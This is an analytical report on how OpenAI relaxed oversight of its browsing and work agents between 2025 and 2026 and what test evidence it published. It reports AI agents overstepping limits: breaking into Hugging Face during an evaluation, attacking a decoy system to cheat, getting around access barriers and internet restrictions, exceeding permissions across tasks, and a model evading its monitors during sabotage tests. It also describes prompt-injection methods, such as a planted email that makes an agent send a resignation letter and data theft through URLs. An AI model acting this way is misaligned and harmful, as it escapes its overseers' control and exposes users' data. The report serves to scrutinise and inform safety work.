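Leaks are harder to stop with a confirmation, because private information can get out without anything that looks like a final step. Typing it into a form or opening a web address that contains it may be enough. In July 2025, OpenAI tested website attacks designed to make the agent fetch sensitive information and send it out. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of them, and the o3 version of Operator resisted 75%. When the information was already in the conversation, ChatGPT agent resisted 78%.

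These tests ran the model without monitors, confirmations or watch mode, so they overstate the danger to users. But they show why OpenAI wanted a person present when the agent could see private information.

Even a user who is watching may be too late to stop a leak. The agent waits for approval before placing an order, but it can leak data in the time it takes a page to load. The user could then stop the agent before it leaked anything else, and change a password if necessary.

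### Banks and other sensitive sites in Atlas

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it promised that the agent would "pause to ensure you're watching" on certain sensitive sites, "such as financial institutions". It no longer named email as an example. The rule may still have covered email, but the omission matters in a browser, where many people stay signed in to their webmail.

OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, gave more detail the next day in a post that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Watch mode would alert the user that the site was sensitive and require them to keep its tab active, pausing the agent if they moved to another tab. Stuckey didn't mention a pause for inactivity, so a user might have been able to leave the tab open and step away while the agent worked.

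Willison tried the agent on GitHub and an online banking site, and neither seemed to trigger watch mode. Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. He wrote that the idea was reasonable in theory, but that he wanted to see it work before counting it as a meaningful protection.

This was one quick, informal test. GitHub and the bank may not have been on OpenAI's list of sensitive sites. Switching applications also differs from switching tabs, since the bank's tab can stay active in a browser behind another window. But the bank was the kind of site OpenAI had named, and Willison saw no sign of the promised alert.

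OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), published that November, repeated Stuckey's description of the safeguard almost word for word. It also told users to watch the agent work on sites such as their bank's, and compared this to keeping their hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still listed the rule in a copy from 24 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI announced the end of Atlas. By then, users could also write their own instructions for the agent, including "approval checkpoints" at which it should stop. Unlike watch mode, these instructions worked only if the model followed them.

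### Leaving the agent alone in an account

The cloud browser launched in July 2026 and worked only on public websites, so it had little need for watch mode. Supervision became relevant on 25 August, when OpenAI let users sign in.

That day, OpenAI invited users to step away even while the agent was working in insurance portals. These portals are similar to the sites watch mode was meant for, since an insurance account can hold medical and financial details. OpenAI therefore had no general rule that users must watch while the agent was in a sensitive account.

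The help page is consistent with this. In the copy from 28 November, OpenAI says a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, but pauses when ChatGPT needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Because the browser stays signed in between tasks, a later task might not need the user, and the agent could read what it needed in an account and report back with no one watching.

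A narrower rule may still apply to some sites. OpenAI's examples of signed-in work include utility accounts and accounting software, but not banks or webmail. For email, OpenAI recommends a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job, so the app's permission settings now provide much of the protection that watch mode provided in webmail.

The clearest remaining requirement for the user to be present is in dots, where the user has to take over to transfer money. This is stricter than watch mode because the user has to make the transfer rather than just watch, but it covers only the transfer, not the rest of what the dot does in the account.

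OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained why users no longer had to keep watching. In July 2025, it had said any change would depend on progress on its other safeguards and on "what we learn from deployment". It didn't cite either when it gave the cloud browser access to people's accounts. On the help page, OpenAI says it tests for prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, but that its safeguards don't remove every risk.

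OpenAI now suggests that users watch ChatGPT work. It tells them to check the screenshots and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site. Those who want to follow along can use the built-in browser in the desktop app.

### Is watching worth the time?

An agent that needs watching saves its user little time, and the problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, which made the agent less useful for complex work. It doesn't attribute this to watch mode. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT Work as able to stay with a project "for hours if needed", which is longer than most people would be willing to watch.

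OpenAI's figures from Operator give a rough idea of how much watching helps. Suppose someone delegates tasks that take ten minutes each and watches them all. If confirmations worked as well as OpenAI claimed, the user would be left with about one serious mistake to spot in every 200 tasks, or 33 hours of watching.

If users caught only half of the mistakes they were asked to confirm, 2.7 serious ones would be left, and watching would catch one about every six hours. (The ten minutes is invented, and both results assume that the watcher never misses anything.)

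Very few people would spend 33 hours watching to avoid one wrong food delivery. They would also be bad at it, because someone who has watched 199 tasks go smoothly probably won't watch the next one closely.

However, the calculation leaves out attacks, which are the best reason to watch. A leaked password reset code could harm the user far more than a wrong delivery, and nobody can undo a leak. The cloud browser's confirmations may not help much either, because OpenAI specifically names sharing personal information among the actions it promises to ask about for site tools, but not for the cloud browser.

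If the user is away and the agent doesn't ask, the automatic monitors have to catch the leak. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes strengthening the automatic defences by using a trained system to look for attacks that work on the agent, so that the company can fix the weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption" of prompt injection by attackers.

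Willison doubts that such defences can be enough. He argues that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because a motivated attacker will keep looking until they find the gap. He also thinks it is unfair to expect ordinary users to make security decisions. That objection also applies to watch mode, which asked people to recognise an attack as it happened.

Dropping the requirement to watch is therefore easier to defend for accounts of little value to a thief, such as a utility account, than for a mailbox or a bank account. OpenAI's advice for Atlas was similar, with Stuckey recommending that people use the agent while logged in only for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites".

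### Memory

ChatGPT's memory lets it draw on details from a user's past conversations. OpenAI turned memory off in ChatGPT agent so that a prompt injection could not extract those details. Otherwise, a malicious review on a shoe shop's website might have gotten the agent to reveal something about the user's health that they had told ChatGPT months earlier. The drawback was that users had to repeat useful details, such as their shoe size, every time.

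It's unclear whether OpenAI ever turned memory back on in ChatGPT agent. Its help page for the agent doesn't mention memory. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted database of AI agents, records that memory was disabled at launch, but it also lists chat history and stored memories among the things the agent can access. The second entry may describe ChatGPT in general rather than the agent.

Three months later, Atlas added a different kind of memory. If the user turned on "browser memories", ChatGPT would remember details from the websites they visited. OpenAI suggested asking it to find all the job postings the user had looked at the week before. By June 2026 at the latest, the agent could use these memories too, according to OpenAI's Atlas help page.

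This brought back much of the risk that OpenAI had avoided in July 2025, since a record of someone's browsing can be as revealing as their chats. The main difference was that browser memories were optional. Users could view or archive them, or delete them by clearing their browsing history. They could also stop ChatGPT from seeing a particular site, which prevented it from forming memories of that site. Parents could switch the feature off for their children.

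An ordinary ChatGPT chat starts with an empty set of files each time, but Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that ChatGPT Work keeps a folder for each session that later sessions can open. He had accumulated 171 folders by the end of August. When several sessions ran at once, a change that one made to a file appeared immediately in the others.

This is useful for long projects. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent that people could run on its own computer, where it could build up files and databases and reuse them in later conversations.

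But it also means that a task can reach material it doesn't need. Someone might have ChatGPT reconcile their invoices in September and shop for shoes in October. A prompt injection on the shoe shop's site could, in principle, direct the agent to the folder with the invoices. It might also leave instructions in a file for a later session to read. Switching off memory would not prevent either.

The cloud browser is more private than Atlas in one respect, because it can't use the history of the user's own browser.

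### The terminal's internet access

ChatGPT agent's terminal could run code, which can send data out much faster than an agent clicking through web pages. OpenAI therefore limited the terminal to GET requests for images, certain datasets (such as commonly used government ones), and related information.

A GET request asks a server for something, such as a picture. Other types, such as POST, are designed to send data to the server. Allowing only GET requests blocks the most obvious way to upload a stolen file, but an attacker can still have the agent add the stolen text to the end of a web address, which the server receives as part of the request. So it also mattered which files the terminal could request. OpenAI didn't publish a list of approved sources, so outsiders can't tell how well the limit worked.

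The agent could still leak information through the browser, but the user might be watching there, and the agent worked one click at a time.

Atlas had stricter limits, which barred its agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or opening other apps on the user's computer. The agent worked among the user's own files and signed-in accounts, so a malicious program could have done more damage than on a remote computer. The help page still listed these restrictions in June 2026.

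In January 2026, Willison reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that OpenAI also blocked code running in ordinary ChatGPT from making general requests to outside sites. The code could install software packages through OpenAI's intermediary servers, and a separate tool could download files from some public addresses.

ChatGPT Work removed most of this protection. On 27 July, Willison (2026) noted that its code was "no longer restricted from accessing the internet". A month later, he added that Work could be given a list of allowed sites but that the default appeared to be "open to all". Code in ordinary ChatGPT was still blocked from the internet. Willison also had Work run code on a page in its browser, which OpenAI had not allowed in Atlas. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reports that OpenAI also planned to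 support downloads in the browsing features that replaced Atlas.

Willison called the internet access by far the most exciting feature for him. Work could copy a software project from GitHub, install whatever the project needed and use it to interact with other websites. The limits on ChatGPT agent's terminal had prevented all of this.

He has also warned for years about what such access makes possible. In a June 2025 post, he called the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". ChatGPT Work can have all three, because it reads the user's accounts and files, visits websites where anyone can post, and runs code that can contact a server an attacker chooses.

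OpenAI took a more cautious approach with Codex, its agent for programmers. According to OpenAI's undated guide *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud version has internet access while it sets up a task, but by default access is off once the agent starts work. OpenAI attributes this default to "elevated security and safety risks", including prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets. It advises users who turn access on to allow only the sites and types of request they need.

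If that guide was still current in August 2026, programmers had to turn on internet access for their agent, while people using ChatGPT Work for shopping or invoices had it by default.

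## What reasons and evidence did OpenAI give for loosening the limits?

When OpenAI gave a reason for loosening a limit, it usually said the change would make its agents more convenient. It also published evidence that its models were getting better at resisting prompt injections and staying within their instructions. But it rarely tied that evidence to a particular change, and it doesn't appear to have set a safety target that an agent had to meet before a limit could be loosened.

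The strongest evidence came with the GPT-6 Astra model, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, nine days after it began letting ChatGPT Work use signed-in websites while the user was away.

### What OpenAI promised in advance

OpenAI released Operator to a small group so that it could monitor how people used the agent, and planned to "slowly roll this out" to others as it learned. The plan covered who would get access but not when the agent might stop asking for confirmation, since OpenAI could give more people access without loosening any limits.

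OpenAI was more direct in July 2025, when it said in the launch post for ChatGPT agent that it would continue to "adjust the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful while ensuring it was safe. It didn't say how it would decide whether the agent was safe. The system card was no more specific about the three limits OpenAI said it might revisit.

OpenAI could have set a simple threshold, such as letting users leave the agent unsupervised in their email once it resisted 99% of attempts to steal data in an outside company's test. Others could then have checked whether OpenAI kept to it.

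For more extreme dangers, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds of dangerous capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, and it classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI has no known equivalent threshold for removing a confirmation or letting the user stop watching.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it wanted people to trust its browser agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". This was the closest it came to setting a target, and though the aim is reasonable, there is no way to measure whether an agent meets it.

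### How OpenAI disclosed the changes

ChatGPT agent had its own page of release notes. A copy from 5 September 2026 lists only two updates: the launch in July 2025 and the extension to Enterprise and Edu customers three weeks later. It contains nothing about the limits or the product's withdrawal, although OpenAI had announced the withdrawal on the help page by then.

OpenAI disclosed more in its general notes for ChatGPT and in its launch posts. The table sorts the main changes by how a user could have found out about them.

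| Change | Disclosure | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can write confirmation rules, March 2026 | Announced with a reason | Products differ in how much risk they can tolerate |
| Users can choose when ChatGPT asks before using apps, June 2026 | Announced with a reason | More control for users |
| The cloud browser works on signed-in sites, August 2026 | Announced with a reason | Users can hand off a task and step away |
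| ChatGPT uses newly connected health data without asking each time, September 2026 | Announced with a reason | Most Health users had already chosen this |
| Dots sign in with saved passwords more easily, December 2026 | Announced with a reason | Signing in is smoother and more reliable |
| ChatGPT can make changes in more connected apps, from March 2026 | Announced without a reason | None beyond the new features |
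| Usage policies allow high-stakes trades with human review, November 2026 | Announced as a clarification, without a reason | None |
| The cloud browser can make payments, by November 2026 | Visible mainly by comparing pages | None |
| No general rule that users must watch signed-in accounts, August 2026 | Visible only by comparing pages | None |

These reasons are mostly about convenience, though for the developer rules OpenAI also said that written policies would let it correct mistakes faster.

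The change to health data is the only one in the table that OpenAI supported with a figure about its users. ChatGPT's Health feature lets people connect medical records and fitness data. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI said that new Health connections would follow the user's general settings for apps, which allow low-risk actions by default. ChatGPT could use the data whenever it was relevant, but would still ask before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI said that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time.

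That is good evidence of what people want but weak evidence about safety, because people may turn off a question they find annoying without thinking about what it protects. Up to 30% of users had not made that choice, and anyone with the same preference who connects their records must now find the setting and change it.

OpenAI has explained some small changes much more precisely. In a February 2026 entry on how long one of its models thinks before answering, it listed three adjustments with their dates and reasons, and admitted that it had reduced one setting by accident. It published nothing comparable on watch mode, which doesn't appear in those notes between late August 2025 and the end of October 2026.

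The gap may be partly due to where OpenAI published its announcements. The same notes have no entry for the launch of Atlas, so they are incomplete. Still, a user who read every entry would not have learned that the rule about watching had changed.

### Did the agents get better at resisting attacks?

The first figures looked good. Operator fell for 23% of the attacks in one of OpenAI's tests, and its monitor caught 99% in another.

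OpenAI reported that it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day after testers found new attacks in one session. This shows that OpenAI could respond quickly to attacks it knew about, but also that the monitor had been missing about one attack in five until testers found them.

By July 2025, OpenAI could compare three models. The table shows the share of attacks each one resisted in the visual browser without monitors, confirmations or watch mode.

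| Type of attack | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent had to go and fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring stray instructions but worse than the o3 version of Operator at protecting data. OpenAI didn't report how many attacks it tried, so some of the difference could be chance. But the results didn't justify relaxing any limits, and OpenAI kept watch mode.

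The evidence on Atlas is harder to use because it consists more of individual attacks than of success rates. Within two days of the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that several people had shown successful injections on social media. One had hidden "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons on a web page, which could put an attacker's text on the clipboard without the user knowing. Stuckey said OpenAI had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

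OpenAI trained a language model to find attacks on Atlas. This automated attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts the browser agent's response and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. It has an advantage over real attackers because OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning.

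One of the attacks it found began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the Atlas agent, which it released to all users. But it published no figures for how often attacks had worked before or after the update, and wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A browser agent has to read text written by strangers to be useful, and experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) called the risks "a feature not a bug".

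The 2026 figures are much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in an automated test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

The 67% and 99.79% resistance rates, reported fourteen months apart, came from different tests, so they don't show how much resistance improved. The newer attacks also came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI had trained Astra against attacks of that kind, which probably raised its score.

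A test with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, used 1,810 attacks from the company's public-style "arena" contests, covering coding, software tools and computer use. When an attacker had 15 tries at a scenario, at least one worked an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra's improvement over Sol is large on this test too, but an attacker who keeps trying still has a realistic chance of success. The test is a useful check, but it is not fully independent because OpenAI took part in it and published the result.

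### Did better models need fewer confirmations?

OpenAI's most relevant evidence on confirmations comes from a different test in the Astra card. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales tools, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be done safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written confirmation policy for when the model should stop and ask the user.

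| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and Astra's by only about an eighth. This supports the idea that a more careful model can safely ask fewer questions.

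But the benefit of asking for confirmation depends on the action. For Astra, the policy still cut unauthorised transactions by more than a third, so these results are a poor argument for letting an agent pay without approval. The policy had no measurable effect on data leaks, which can happen between confirmations.

OpenAI designed the tasks to cause problems, so the percentages don't indicate how often ordinary users run into them. OpenAI also didn't use the results to argue for fewer confirmations. The policy remains the default for users.

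OpenAI published these results after introducing the looser app settings and signed-in browsing. It had published some evidence earlier, from the GPT-Red tests it introduced with GPT-5.6, and it may have had more that it didn't publish. But the August release note on signed-in websites cites no tests.

OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the Astra card the day it launched them. In one test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 emails to a dot, 166 of them malicious. None of the 16,600 malicious emails made a dot leak information, forward mail or divert a payment. In another test, the attacker kept rewriting a single email in response to the dot's behaviour, and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

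These results are impressive, although zero failures in 100 runs could still happen if the true failure rate were as high as 3%. Human testers did find problems with how dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval, and OpenAI then changed its confirmation policy. It judged the remaining attacks acceptable for a launch because they usually needed both a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

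Dots were less reliable at keeping one job separate from another. OpenAI gave them a first task, several related ones and then a final task, often changing what they had permission to do without saying so. Dots went moderately beyond their permission in 8.6% of cases with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. Typically they carried information from one task into another or edited a shared document. OpenAI found no severe cases and thought a reasonable user might not strongly object to the moderate ones. But the rate more than doubled as tasks accumulated, as they do when someone leaves an assistant running for weeks.

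### Incidents and tighter controls in 2026

OpenAI was also tightening some controls during this period, mostly because of what its agents did in training and testing.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on difficult hacking problems in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test in which a model could cheat by attacking a decoy system instead of solving its assigned problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without the cybersecurity safeguards that apply to customers, and warned that Astra's result doesn't prove it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

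Another of the card's tests, closer to ordinary use, checked whether models would look for a way around a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol did so in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, but an agent that tries to get around access barriers is poorly suited to unsupervised work in someone's accounts.

In late September, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and other use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, connected it to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training. Neither incident involved ChatGPT Work misusing a customer's money while shopping. OpenAI launched dots, which run on Astra, within days of announcing the pause, so the pause evidently did not apply to every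 consumer product.

OpenAI's internal rules are stricter than any that ChatGPT users see. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

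As a related safeguard for Astra customers, OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use for signs that the agent has misunderstood its instructions. If the monitor finds a possible case, OpenAI may pause or stop the conversation so the user can review it and decide how to proceed, according to the September release note.

The monitor does part of the job that watch mode used to do. If an agent shopping for shoes starts forwarding the user's emails, the monitor might stop it even when nobody is at the screen. Unlike watch mode, the monitor has to detect that something is wrong. OpenAI has not described the monitor as a replacement for watch mode.

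OpenAI itself reported a weakness in the monitor. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read along with other things. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stressed that this evidence came largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall.

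OpenAI tightened two other controls in 2026. In June, it made Lockdown Mode available to everyone with a ChatGPT account. This optional setting reduces the risk of data theft by switching off features including live web browsing, file downloads and agent mode, so people who turn it on can't have the agent buy things for them. The protection is strong because it doesn't depend on the model spotting an attack. Astra also refuses more hacking requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with disallowed requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol.

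### Staged caution or convenience?

A favourable reading is that OpenAI started with strict limits and eased them as its safeguards improved. It kept watch mode when ChatGPT agent did worse on data theft, and it let the cloud browser sign in to websites only with a phishing check. It still requires the user's approval for purchases.

Signing in to one site at a time, as users do in the cloud browser, also follows OpenAI's safety advice. In December 2025, OpenAI told Atlas users to avoid giving the agent access to their existing logins when a task didn't need them, or else to sign in only to specific sites.

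The less favourable reading is that OpenAI loosened the limits to make its agents more useful, before it had published the evidence to justify doing so. The reasons it gave support this reading, since none was that the agent had passed a test it used to fail. Competition may also have played a part, but that is a guess, because OpenAI didn't mention competitors when it announced signed-in browsing or the Health change.

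The readings are partly compatible, because a company can want a more convenient product and also wait until it thinks the product is safe. They differ on what OpenAI would have done if its test results had been worse. The Astra results make a reasonable case for asking users to confirm fewer minor actions, although they came after some of the changes. The case is weaker for leaving an agent alone in an insurance account or a mailbox, where the main danger is a leak. In the workplace test, Astra still sent data where it shouldn't in 4.5% of cases with the confirmation policy on.
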